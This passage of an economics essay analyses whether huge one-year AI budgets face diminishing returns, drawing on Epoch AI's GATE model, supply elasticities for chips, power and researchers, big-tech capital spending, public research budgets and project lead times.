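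A simplified version shows how strongly the best budget responds to the value of the prize. Suppose a year's spending x is worth v × x^0.25, where v is the value of the prize. Spending should rise until the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar, which happens when x = (v/4)^(4/3). If the prize becomes 37 times as valuable, the best budget becomes about 125 times as large. That is about the ratio of $25 trillion to the $200 billion a year that GATE starts with for compute. If spending above some cap added nothing, the best budget could never exceed that cap, however valuable the prize. The recommendation of $25 trillion therefore depends on assuming that the curve keeps its shape far beyond any observed level of spending.

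The recommended level of investment also depends on who makes the decision. In GATE, a single benevolent planner runs the world economy, knows how much compute full automation requires and counts the benefits to everyone. Real companies know much less and capture only part of the value. GATE has optional settings for both problems, and each tends to lower investment. Epoch AI says that the $25 trillion figure raises several puzzles, although it has also moved towards the view that the world may be underinvesting in AI. The hosts of a podcast episode on the model, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, were startled that its default scenario has the world economy growing by 23 per cent in 2027. Ordinary growth in 2027 would not refute the model's returns curve, because nobody spent the $25 trillion in 2025 that the scenario assumes.

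### Buying compute without researchers

A model with a single research input R doesn't distinguish between compute and researchers, but a sudden rise in spending may buy a lot of one and little of the other. How much research then speeds up depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is high, a company short of researchers can make up for it by running more experiments. When σ is close to zero, extra compute adds almost nothing without more researchers to use it.

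The table uses economists' standard formula for such cases, with researchers and compute counting equally at the start and the number of researchers held fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Research effort with 10 times the compute | With 100 times the compute | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | None |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | None |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
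| 0.2 | 1.2 times | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| Close to 0 | 1 times | 1 times | 1 times |

These figures are multiples of research effort. The pace of progress rises by less, because some of the effort is duplicated. When σ is below 1, there is in practice a limit to how far extra compute can raise research effort. With σ at 0.5, the first tenfold increase in compute raises research effort by 80 per cent, and the next tenfold increase raises it by only 9 per cent more.

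*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) proves a similar limit for research in which AI can do some tasks and only people can do the rest. If L is the number of researchers, α (alpha) is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ is below 1 and now measures substitution between tasks, then the greatest possible research effort is:

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

With unlimited compute, the tasks AI can do no longer hold research back, and all the researchers move to the remaining tasks, which then set the limit. If AI can do half the tasks and σ is 0.5, research becomes at most four times as productive as it would be with people alone. If AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, with the same σ, the limit is a hundred times. Buying more chips for the same AI systems would not raise this limit, but it can rise quickly if AI learns to do more of the tasks, so money that looks wasted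 in March might be useful by December.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ for leading AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They looked at how the companies' mix of compute and labour changed as relative prices changed. Compute and labour are strong substitutes in their baseline analysis, but σ is close to zero in an alternative analysis.

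The two analyses disagree because they treat compute differently. The second accounts for the growing amount of compute needed to run experiments at the scale of the best current models. Suppose a company's research compute grows tenfold while a full-scale experiment also becomes ten times as large. Under the first method, the company has used far more compute per researcher, which suggests that compute can readily replace people. Under the second, it can run only as many full-scale experiments as before, so it has not replaced people with compute. The right method depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If they can, cheap compute and clever researchers might be enough for rapid progress. Otherwise, rapid progress would require more chips, even with a huge increase in research talent.

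Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their data on research compute and wages are limited. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Companies have been expanding staff and compute at similar rates, with staff numbers growing two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so there are few cases where one rose sharply while the other stayed flat. Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both.

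σ matters for very large budgets because it is doubtful that anyone can hire ten times as many good researchers within a year. If the extra money could buy both inputs in proportion, only λ would determine how far returns fell.

### Research that improves only one part

Returns to research can also level off when the money improves only one part of an AI system. In one model that Cunningham and colleagues describe, training requires two stages, and the total compute is the sum of what each uses. If each stage uses half the compute, making one of them infinitely efficient only doubles overall efficiency. Some parts can also improve only up to a fixed limit. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast, however many engineers work on it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making a model run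 faster, so progress may come in spurts that end when the remaining stage limits further gains.

Their most extreme example produces a return of exactly zero. An earlier study found evidence that many past improvements in algorithms save much more compute in large models than in small ones. To illustrate this, Cunningham and colleagues suppose that capability equals training compute (T) multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithmic efficiency (A). If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing, because the company lacks the compute to exploit the better algorithms. Unlike the curves in Davidson's model and GATE, this one has a cap on the gains from research spending, which rises only when the company gets more chips.

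They don't claim that AI works this way. Companies may have found algorithms that suit large models simply because they were building large models. If so, a shortage of chips would lead them to look for a different kind of algorithm.

### Feedback from better AI

AI systems now do some of the research that produces their successors, so a year of very high spending could also speed up the years that follow. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong this feedback must be for progress to accelerate even if the supply of people and training compute stopped growing. Leaving aside the effect of AI on company revenues, their condition is that three quantities multiply to more than 1:

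- the return to research, λ/β, which they set at 1;
- the proportional rise in research effort from each extra unit of AI capability;
- the extra capability that comes from better algorithms.

Capability here means an AI model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Multiplying algorithmic efficiency by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points. The condition therefore holds if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15 per cent.

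Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8, which the AI company Anthropic released in 2026, scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefit to engineers was still doubtful. Anthropic's staff later said in a survey that a recent Claude model made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, compounded. The researchers think the staff probably overestimated the gain. A boost to people's own tasks also overstates the boost to research as a whole, because research needs compute too. But the effect of each point seems to be growing, so the researchers do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

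Combining these figures with GATE's gives a rough estimate of the effects of a one-year surge. Raising spending on software research from $5 billion to $50 billion left algorithms 23 per cent more efficient at the end of the year, or about 1.4 points on the index. At 9 per cent a point, research effort in the following year would be about an eighth higher, which with λ at 0.4 would speed up progress by about 5 per cent. But the surge would also use up some of the easier improvements, which in GATE would slow progress by 6 or 7 per cent. If spending went back to $5 billion, progress in the second year would be slightly slower than without the surge, although it would start from a higher level. Somewhat stronger feedback would make second-year progress slightly faster than without the surge.

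OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding tools had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this growth out of their main calculation because they don't know how large the share is. It may still be a small part of the budget if it started near zero.

### Scaling laws and annual budgets

The power laws that gwern mentioned in the Econlib discussion are scaling laws, which predict how well a single model will perform from a few facts about it, such as its size and the amount of training data. The curve linking training compute to the Epoch Capabilities Index is similar. It is close to logarithmic over a very wide range, and each tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 points.

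A company's annual budget pays for much more than one model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, with most of the rest going into experiments. Ten times the budget therefore need not mean ten times the compute in the final run. Some of the money also goes into algorithms that let later models perform better with the same compute. On the other hand, buying compute quickly raises its price, which reduces the return on spending but is not part of a scaling law. Returns to a company's budget could therefore diminish much faster or much more slowly than its scaling law suggests.

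*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) models how the performance gap between expensive and cheap models changes over time, and finds that diminishing returns to scale could let the cheap ones come to perform almost as well. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that every thousandfold increase in compute halves a model's avoidable errors, and that a leading company always uses a thousand times as much compute as a small rival. If the rival's model makes 80 avoidable errors in a test, the leader's makes 40. After both increase their compute a thousandfold, the rival's makes 40 and the leader's makes 20. The leader still uses a thousand times as much compute, but its advantage has shrunk from 40 errors to 20. This would give an investor reason to expect little lasting profit from an enormous one-year budget, even though the spending produced a better model.

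The record up to 2026 fits diminishing returns, but it doesn't show that AI has stopped improving. On the logarithmic curve, the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 correspond to about twelve times as much effective compute. Developers have kept the index rising by greatly increasing their inputs. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and better algorithms have made each unit of compute more effective.

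However, equal steps on the index have not been equally useful. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. If that pattern continues, the gap between models in test errors could shrink while the gap in their value grows. *Meek Models* would then be right about performance, but the leading company could still earn a good return on its larger budget.

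## Scarce chips, power and researchers: when extra money raises prices

The steep cost of extra chips in Epoch AI's GATE model is one example of a problem that affects every input to AI. If memory makers can produce only 5 per cent more chips this year, buyers who spend twice as much will mostly pay higher prices for the same chips. Their recorded investment will double, but nearly all of the increase will go to the memory makers.

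How much of a bigger budget disappears in this way depends on the supply elasticity, ε (epsilon), which is the percentage by which the quantity supplied rises when the price rises by 1 per cent. If ε is constant, the quantity Q that sellers supply at price P is:

Q = k × P^ε

Here k is a constant. Total spending, X, is price times quantity. Solving the equation for P and multiplying by Q gives spending in terms of quantity, and rearranging that gives two rules:

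Q grows in proportion to X^(ε/(1+ε))

P grows in proportion to X^(1/(1+ε))

The two exponents add up to 1, so any rise in spending divides between quantity and price. The first, ε/(1+ε), is a returns exponent like η in earlier sections.

| Supply elasticity (ε) | Returns exponent | Quantity with ten times the money | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 times | 10 times |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 1.2 times | 8.1 times |
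| 0.43 | 0.30 | 2.0 times | 5.0 times |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 2.2 times | 4.6 times |
| 1 | 0.50 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 5 | 0.83 | 6.8 times | 1.5 times |

Cook and Corlouer's exponent of 0.3 for safety research corresponds to an ε of about 0.43. Scarcity of researchers could therefore explain all of that exponent, even if every new project were as good as existing ones. If projects also get worse as the field expands, the two effects compound. GATE's figure of 0.35 for the extra labour that money buys corresponds to an ε of about 0.54, before allowing for duplicated work.

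When ε is zero, even the first extra dollar buys no additional quantity. Few inputs have a strictly fixed supply, but some come close over a few months, such as researchers with ten years' experience of training large models. Buyers can spend carefully and still end the year with what they would have had anyway. Sellers receive the extra money and can spend it on something else, so buyers' zero return is not an equal loss to society.

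The elasticity applies to all buyers combined. A company that makes 1 per cent of the purchases in a market can double its order at close to the old price, so its own returns curve is almost a straight line. But if every company doubles its order, the price rises. One company's last billion can therefore buy about as much as its first, even when the industry's last hundred billion bought very little.

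AI companies can also outbid other users of the same goods. Let s be AI's share of all purchases and d the percentage by which other buyers cut back when the price rises by 1 per cent. For small changes, the elasticity that AI buyers face is:

(ε + d × (1 − s)) / s

Suppose, with invented figures, that ε is 0.1 and d is 0.5. When AI takes 30 per cent of the market, its buyers face an elasticity of 1.5, and 1 per cent more money gets them 0.6 per cent more of the good. When AI takes 80 per cent, the elasticity is 0.25, and 1 per cent more money gets them 0.2 per cent more. Early growth in AI spending could thus raise prices fairly little because there were plenty of other customers to displace. Even a steady record of such growth would be a poor guide to how much the next large increase in spending would buy.

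### Investment by the largest technology companies

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta are spending enough to test these curves. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined capital spending at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 per cent from a year earlier. That quarter's spending also equalled 84 per cent of their total for 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $250 billion. They plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, nearly three times the 2024 total.

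| | Third quarter of 2026 | Growth on a year earlier | Plan for 2026, in January | Plan for 2026, in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | 118% | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | 114% | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | 30% | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | 80% | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

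Some of this money has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud business accounted for only $51.1 billion of its $78.7 billion. But AI is the main reason for the growth, and the companies expect spending to keep rising. Amazon plans to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, Alphabet expects a significant increase, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely. SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, has planned a sharper jump, from $88.1 billion of investment in 2026 to $278 billion for its data centres in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times.

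In April 2026 Microsoft told investors that it expected to invest roughly $190 billion in the calendar year, including about $25 billion because components had become more expensive. SiliconANGLE (2026) attributed the $25 billion to higher prices for memory chips and other parts, and reported that the total was 61 per cent higher than in 2025, which implies about $118 billion for that year. Without the higher prices, the 2026 plan would have cost $165 billion, or 1.40 times the 2025 total, so higher component prices account for the remaining factor of 1.15.

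Microsoft's capital spending rose by $9.1 billion in a single quarter, from $31.9 billion in January–March to $41 billion in April–June. The company had said in advance that component prices would account for about $5 billion of the increase, or just over half. This split, like the earlier one, is only illustrative.

| | 2026 plan (as of April), compared with 2025 | April–June 2026, compared with January–March |
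|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1.61 times | 1.29 times |
| Quantity | 1.40 times | 1.13 times |
| Price | 1.15 times | 1.14 times |
| Share of the extra dollars that went on higher prices | 35% | 55% |
| Implied returns exponent | 0.70 | 0.48 |

The annual split assumes that Microsoft measured the $25 billion against 2025 prices. Both splits account only for component prices, so any rise in the cost of construction, power equipment or land would make the true quantities smaller. But the table also ignores improvements in chip design, which let a dollar's worth of chips at constant prices do more computing each year. The quarterly figure is also uneven because Microsoft records the full value of a lease when it begins.

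Even so, the exponents are well above Cook and Corlouer's 0.3. At 0.70, ten times the money would buy five times as much, and at 0.48 it would buy three times as much. I would not use either exponent to forecast the effect of a tenfold increase, because Microsoft's spending rose by only 61 per cent. The exponent for the single quarter is lower, as one would expect if suppliers need time to respond, but one quarter is very thin evidence.

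Microsoft has since lowered its 2026 total twice, but not because components became cheaper. In July it reduced the figure to $175 billion because an accounting change moved some data-centre leases out of capital spending. In October it reduced the figure to $170 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. It was still reporting higher memory and storage costs.

Physical measures also suggest that large buyers are getting a lot for their money. TVN24's *Zainwestują miliardy w rozwój AI* reports that Meta has said it will nearly double its total computing capacity in 2026. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2025) reported that Microsoft planned to increase its AI capacity by 80 per cent in the year to June 2026. If ε were near zero across the whole supply chain, increases this large would be very hard to achieve. But capacity accumulates from year to year, so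 a company that doubles it two years running has to install twice as much in the second year, and would have to spend twice as much even if prices stayed the same. Some of the capacity that opened in 2026 was also ordered before the latest price rises.

Prices may also understate the scarcity. When sellers ration by waiting list, a buyer who tries to spend more may face a longer wait instead of a higher price. Microsoft said in April that it expected to be short of capacity at least until the end of 2026, even with the larger budget.

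### What other buyers give up

Memory is the clearest case of AI companies outbidding other buyers. Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, reports that consumer memory prices rose by more than 170 per cent in a year, and that the manufacturer Micron decided to leave the consumer market and supply its larger customers. A price rise that steep means that some of the extra memory used for AI would otherwise have gone into computers that people put off buying.

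Microsoft is on both sides of this market. In April, it forecast that revenue from Windows licences sold to computer makers would fall by a high-teens percentage in the following quarter. It attributed about six percentage points of that fall to higher memory costs, which were raising computer prices and shrinking the market. Revenue fell only 5 per cent that quarter because computer makers kept building up stock ahead of further price rises. In July–September it fell 27 per cent. Microsoft attributed this to weaker demand, but also to computer makers using up those stocks and to unusually strong sales a year earlier, when it ended support for Windows 10.

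Electricity is harder to move. Wells cites an estimate that data centres used more than a quarter of Virginia's electricity in 2023, before the investment of 2026. A new data centre there competes with local households and businesses for power, regardless of the world's total generating capacity.

AI investment could also crowd out other investment through the capital markets. Murugaboopathy (2026), in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*, adds Oracle to the four companies above and finds that their combined capital spending doubled to $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026. This exceeded their operating cash flow of $542.9 billion, for the first time in records going back to 2011. They cut share buybacks by 83 per cent, from $81.8 billion to $13.6 billion. Amazon raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt in the third quarter.

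Shareholders could have put the $68 billion they did not receive in buybacks into other businesses, and the lenders could have bought other bonds. Some crowding out is therefore likely, but these figures do not measure it. A rise in borrowing costs for comparable companies outside AI would be better evidence.

### Pay for AI researchers

The arithmetic for chips also applies to people. Under GATE's assumption about labour, a field that doubles its wage bill gets about 28 per cent more work done and pays about 57 per cent more per unit of work. If it spends ten times as much on wages, it gets 2.2 times the work and pays 4.5 times as much per unit.

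In October 2025 Meta said it expected pay for AI talent to be the second-largest cause of growth in its 2026 expenses, after computing, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as ‘Superintelligence’ Drive Accelerates*. Meta (2025) expected total expenses of $116–118 billion for 2025, up 22–24 per cent, and significantly faster growth in 2026, which implies at least $25 billion of additional expenses that year. Meta did not separate the cost of hiring more people from the cost of paying the same people more.

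The rapid growth in staff at leading AI companies suggests that a single employer can add researchers without much difficulty. It is much harder for the whole field to do so, because many of these recruits already worked on AI somewhere else. If one company doubles a researcher's pay to lure her from a rival, spending on AI research rises but the number of AI researchers stays the same. Research may still benefit somewhat if she has better colleagues or more computing power in the new job.

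A company's spending on pay could also increase its own output while reducing the supply of basic research that every company uses. Wells describes work by Roman Jurowetzki and colleagues, who found that young researchers at top universities had been moving to company laboratories over the past decade, and that leading researchers produced less novel and influential exploratory science after they moved. The move may not have caused this change, because researchers who were already turning towards commercial problems may have been more likely to leave.

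Safety organisations hire from the same pool as AI companies. If the companies raise pay by half and a safety group has to match them, a fixed salary budget pays for a third fewer people. Safety donors can do little about this, but their field's small size makes it easier to expand. AI safety employs a small share of the people who could do the work, which means a high elasticity in the formula above. A tenfold increase in safety salaries could draw people from the rest of AI, whereas the same increase in all AI salaries would have to draw them from outside AI. How much this helps depends on how many AI researchers want to work on safety and how long they need to become good at it.

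### Evidence from public research budgets

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, compared US government research spending with the wages of scientists and engineers, using the Current Population Survey, a large official household survey. He expected much of any increase in funding to go to higher wages, because most research spending is on salaries and the supply of scientists responds little to pay in the short run.

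The data covered 1968 to 1994, when defence took a large share of federal research money. As Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999) explains, federal spending raised the pay of aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, had no such gains, so a general rise in engineers' pay is less likely to explain the result.

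Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of the effect of research subsidies may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. If those estimates assume that each extra dollar buys a dollar's worth of extra research, the true figure is between 67 and 77 cents, and higher wages absorb the rest. The Forbes ASAP article overstates this by saying that most of the money went into salaries rather than more inventive activity.

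A range of 67 to 77 cents in the dollar corresponds to a returns exponent of about 0.7. The match with Microsoft's annual figure is probably a coincidence, since Goolsbee's estimate concerns Cold War engineers and Microsoft's figure concerns memory chips. Goolsbee's estimate is good evidence that part of a moderate increase in spending goes to higher pay. But federal research budgets never multiplied within a year during the period he studied, so it doesn't show whether most of a tenfold increase would go to pay.

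He also found a cost to people outside the programme. When the government hires electrical engineers for defence work, computer manufacturers that receive none of the subsidy have to pay their own engineers more, and can then afford less research. Total research in the country therefore rises by less than public research does. Private AI spending could likewise raise salaries for universities and safety groups, leaving them able to afford less research.

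The best-known case of a rapid increase is the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research. Congress doubled its budget between 1998 and 2003, after which growth slowed sharply. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) examined this case in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* to judge a proposal to double other science budgets. In their summary, they write that the rapid rise and the slowdown together created "substantial adjustment problems" in the market for research. According to SSTI, a non-profit that follows American science policy, they argue that rapid increases are much less effective than steady ones.

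The reason is that the cost of expanding seems to rise faster than the speed of expansion. Suppose this adjustment cost is the square of the number of laboratories added in a year. Adding 100 laboratories in one year would cost 10,000 units. Adding 20 a year for five years would cost 400 units a year, or 2,000 in all, a fifth as much. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a shorter account of the same research in Issues in Science and Technology, says any cost curve of this general shape favours gradual growth. It also says studies find adjustment costs to be higher for research than for other investment.

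Much of the harm fell on young scientists. Senior researchers used the new money to hire postdocs, who have a doctorate but do not yet run a laboratory, and the number of postdocs grew rapidly. When the budget stopped growing, many newly trained scientists competed for a limited number of independent posts. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* (Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley, 2015) compared biomedical postdocs before and after the government's 1997 decision to increase the budget, and found that people spent longer as postdocs after the decision, with no significant change in their research productivity.

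The budget increase bought more labour, mostly at the junior end. This differs from Goolsbee's result, in which established engineers earned more. The two results are consistent if the supply of beginners is elastic and the supply of experienced people is not. A safety field given ten times the money might find plenty of applicants for junior posts and very few people able to supervise them.

The NIH budget grew by about 15 per cent a year when it doubled over five years, which makes its case more worrying for AI, where spending can grow much faster. The four technology companies increased their spending by 84 per cent in one year, and in some scenarios safety funding rises more than tenfold. But the NIH's problems came partly from the slowdown, and one budget that rose and then fell cannot show how much trouble a rapid increase would have caused if the money had kept growing.

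### How quickly new supply arrives

The standard reply is that high prices are temporary because they attract new supply. Memory makers build factories, students choose better-paid subjects, and prices fall again. In the formula, this means that ε, the elasticity of supply, rises with time. If ε were 0.2 in the first year, 1 after three years and 5 after ten, a permanent tenfold rise in spending would buy 1.5 times as much at first, 3.2 times after three years and 6.8 times after ten. These elasticities are invented, but there is some evidence on how fast supply grows.

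The world's stock of AI chips has recently grown 3.3-fold a year, at far lower cost than GATE's formula implies. Under that formula, a year of such growth would cost more than a hundred times the value of the existing stock. Better chip designs may explain some of the growth, and manufacturers who have seen demand coming for years can prepare for it. Still, GATE probably overestimates the cost of expansion that suppliers expect, though it may be more accurate for a sudden surge. A chip factory takes about two years to build, so one started in response to this year's prices could not supply this year's buyers.

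Supply shortages have lasted longer than Microsoft expected. In mid-2025 it thought they would ease in the year to June 2026, but by October 2025 it had dropped that forecast. In April 2026 it expected them to last at least until the end of the year. In October its demand still exceeded its supply, and its spending plans for the first half of 2027 allowed for higher memory and storage costs. Demand grew as well, so the shortages don't show that suppliers failed to respond. New supply can arrive on time without lowering prices if buyers raise their budgets again.

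Buyers can respond to a shortage faster than factories can, by getting more out of the equipment they already have. Microsoft reported in October that it had increased the work its hardware did for its Copilot assistants by more than 50 per cent in one quarter. Scarcity gives engineers a strong reason to look for such gains, although they might have found many of them anyway.

Training people takes longer than building most factories, and journalists and lawyers cannot become electrical engineers in a few months. Goolsbee accepted that higher pay may eventually draw more students into science, but thought raising everyone's salary was a roundabout way to do that. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, was more doubtful. He argued that American innovation policy had subsidised the demand for scientists without checking whether universities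 would train more, and that the way higher education worked limited how much universities could respond. If he is right, money for doctoral places would increase the supply of researchers more than the same money spent on outbidding other employers.

Suppliers also respond faster if they expect the money to last. A factory or a doctorate is a bad investment if demand disappears before it is finished. This happened to many NIH postdocs, and the owners of unneeded data centres could suffer similar losses. A donor who offers ten times the usual money for only one year therefore gives people no reason to train for the field. Long contracts can reassure suppliers. By the end of September 2026, for example, Alphabet had committed to buy $924 billion of equipment, energy and other supplies in future years.

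## Work that cannot be hurried: lead times, serial steps and large teams

Higher prices are only one reason a very large budget may achieve little within a year. Even if prices did not rise, a data centre would take a year or more to build, an experiment would have to finish before anyone could learn from it, and new staff would need time to learn the work.

### Lead times

Lead time is the delay between committing money and putting what it buys into use. The table combines estimates from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (September 2025) with figures that Quartz (2026) gathered from trade publications.

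| What the money pays for | Lead time |
|---|---|
| Renting AI chips, up to about $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying AI chips, up to about $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A very large data centre | 1.5 to 3 years |
| More capacity in an existing chip factory | About 2 years |
| A large power transformer | 2.5 years |
| A transformer that connects a power station to the grid | 2.8 years |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | 4 to 5 years |
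| New transmission lines | 5 to 10 years |
| A gas turbine | Up to 7 years |

The lead time given for a new chip factory is more than double the construction time assumed in GATE because it includes permits and other preparation. Memory chips are made in similar factories, so new memory plants probably take years too.

On these figures, a company that decides in January to spend an extra $500 million can have more compute by the summer. An extra $10 billion probably requires a new data centre, and most of that money will add no compute that year. Returns within the year therefore rise with spending at first and then flatten, as they would if they were capped, but the returns on the later billions are only delayed. A company would be wrong to cancel the project because of its results in December.

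Delay harms some spenders more than others. An investor whose compute arrives late loses a year or two of income, but a safety donor may lose the full value of the purchase if AGI arrives before the machines do. If AGI had a 20 per cent chance of arriving each year, compute with a two-year lead time would have a 64 per cent chance of arriving in time to be useful.

Lead times vary a good deal between projects. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, but GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports a range in Epoch AI's data from just over a year to about 3.6 years. Grid upgrades may also take less time than the table suggests once regulators have authorised them. Nieboer's *Scarcity Distortions*, a note for the energy analysts Enverus, found that nine in ten of 5,901 completed transmission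 upgrades entered service within roughly five years of authorisation, not counting the earlier time spent on applications and studies.

Spending more money can sometimes avoid a delay. The AI company xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was normal. *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the infrastructure firm Crusoe built a 300-megawatt gas plant on its site in Abilene, Texas, because it needed more electricity than the grid could yet supply. Other data centres have used refurbished jet engines to generate power. Developers can also order equipment early. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the oil company Chevron ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before it signed the contract to supply Microsoft with their electricity.

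These methods work much better for one company than for the whole industry. If every developer orders turbines early, the manufacturer's waiting list grows but the number of turbines stays the same. Customers have asked GE Vernova to build 116 gigawatts of gas turbines, of which Nieboer counts 53 gigawatts as firm orders and 63 gigawatts as reservations. Much of this year's extra money may therefore be paying for places on a waiting list.

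The queues also make the shortage look worse than it is. The energy economist Severin Borenstein, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Economist Warns Data Center Interconnection Requests May Be Inflated* (2026), says developers routinely ask several utilities for power for a single project and build wherever they can get it first. Texas has received more than 1,800 connection requests, totaling over five times the grid's current peak capacity, and nobody expects developers to build everything they have requested power for. Borenstein still thinks there is too little equipment to meet near-term demand.

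### Do lead times grow with the size of the project?

Epoch AI argued in a 2025 article that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the lead time, because the company outgrows one source of supply after another. It first rents chips, then buys them, then has to build data centres and power stations, and eventually needs new chip factories. Epoch AI also expected investors to expand in stages, waiting to see what one stage earned before paying for the next, so longer lead times would also delay each investment decision.

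The delays add up. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year, which would bring it to a trillion dollars around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch AI expected OpenAI to reach that level around 2035. A simple calculation gives nearly the same date. Reaching a trillion dollars takes a little over five steps of 2.2-fold growth, and if each step takes about four months longer than the one before, the total is more than nine years instead of five.

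The article isn't consistent about the size of the effect. A later passage puts it at eight months per tenfold increase and says that four months is plausible. With four months, the same calculation gives a date of about 2032. Epoch AI also expected that AI companies could keep enlarging their training runs for another year or two by diverting compute from other uses.

The large technology companies committed much of their capital spending for 2026 before they could know what the previous data centres would earn. This is evidence against the idea of cautious expansion in stages. It is weaker evidence about lead times, because many of the projects started since the article appeared are still under construction.

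There may already have been one slowdown of this kind. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports the argument that companies temporarily stopped scaling up pretraining, the first stage of training, partly because even the richest needed time to build data centres. Researchers had also found more efficient ways to turn compute into better performance. So the shortage of chips limited the growth of pretraining, but companies kept improving their models in other ways.

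### Steps that have to happen in order

Some research is slow because each step depends on the result of the one before it. Suppose a project takes one team ten months. Eight months of the work can be divided among any number of teams, but the steps that make up the other two months must be done in order. With n teams, the project takes 2 + 8/n months.

| Teams | Months to finish | Speed, compared with one team |
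|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.7 times |
| 4 | 4 | 2.5 times |
| 10 | 2.8 | 3.6 times |
| 100 | 2.08 | 4.8 times |
| No limit | 2 | 5 times |

However much money the funder spends, the project can't go more than five times faster. Computer scientists know this rule as Amdahl's law. The speed levels off so smoothly that a forecaster could easily misread past data. The first tenfold increase in teams multiplies the speed by 3.6, which looks like a power curve with an exponent of 0.55. A forecaster who trusted that curve would expect the next tenfold increase to multiply the speed by 3.6 again, but it would add only 35 per cent.

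The limit applies to a single line of work. A funder with money for a hundred teams could put ten on this project and ten on each of nine others, and all ten projects would finish in 2.8 months. A serial step therefore reduces the return on a huge budget more when there are few other worthwhile projects, or when the field's most important results depend on a long chain of earlier ones.

A long training run seems to be a serial step, since researchers can't fully test a model until its training ends, but more chips could remove part of the delay. Epoch AI finds that training times for the leading language models have grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. It expects them to reach nine months around 2027, beyond which longer runs stop making economic sense. A company that learned only from nine-month runs would finish about one a year. But training divides well across chips, so a company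 with ten times as many could in principle do the same run in about four weeks. Part of the delay is a choice, because companies have let runs grow longer to get larger models.

### The price of finishing sooner

Economists first studied the trade-off between time and cost in weapons programmes. In a 1962 book, Merton Peck and F. M. Scherer described three ways to speed up a development project: assign more talented people to it, start later tests before the earlier ones have finished, or try several approaches at once. Each costs more, because extra people add less and less, a test that starts early may examine the wrong thing, and most of the parallel approaches turn out to be unnecessary.

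*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) returns to an example that the economist Richard Nelson published in 1961. An air force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. It has a 40 per cent chance of proving to be a good design, which costs another $50 million and takes another 20 months to finish. Otherwise it is a poor design, which costs another $100 million and takes another 50 months. When the air force builds several prototypes at once, it goes on to develop a good one if there is one.

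The table extends Nelson's figures to ten prototypes and adds Scherer's alternative, in which the air force builds prototypes one at a time and stops at the first good design, or after the third if none is good.

| Strategy | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Up to three prototypes, one after another | 65.7 months | $80.4 million |
| One prototype | 58.0 months | $90.0 million |
| Two at once | 50.8 months | $88.0 million |
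| Three at once | 46.5 months | $90.8 million |
| Five at once | 42.3 months | $103.9 million |
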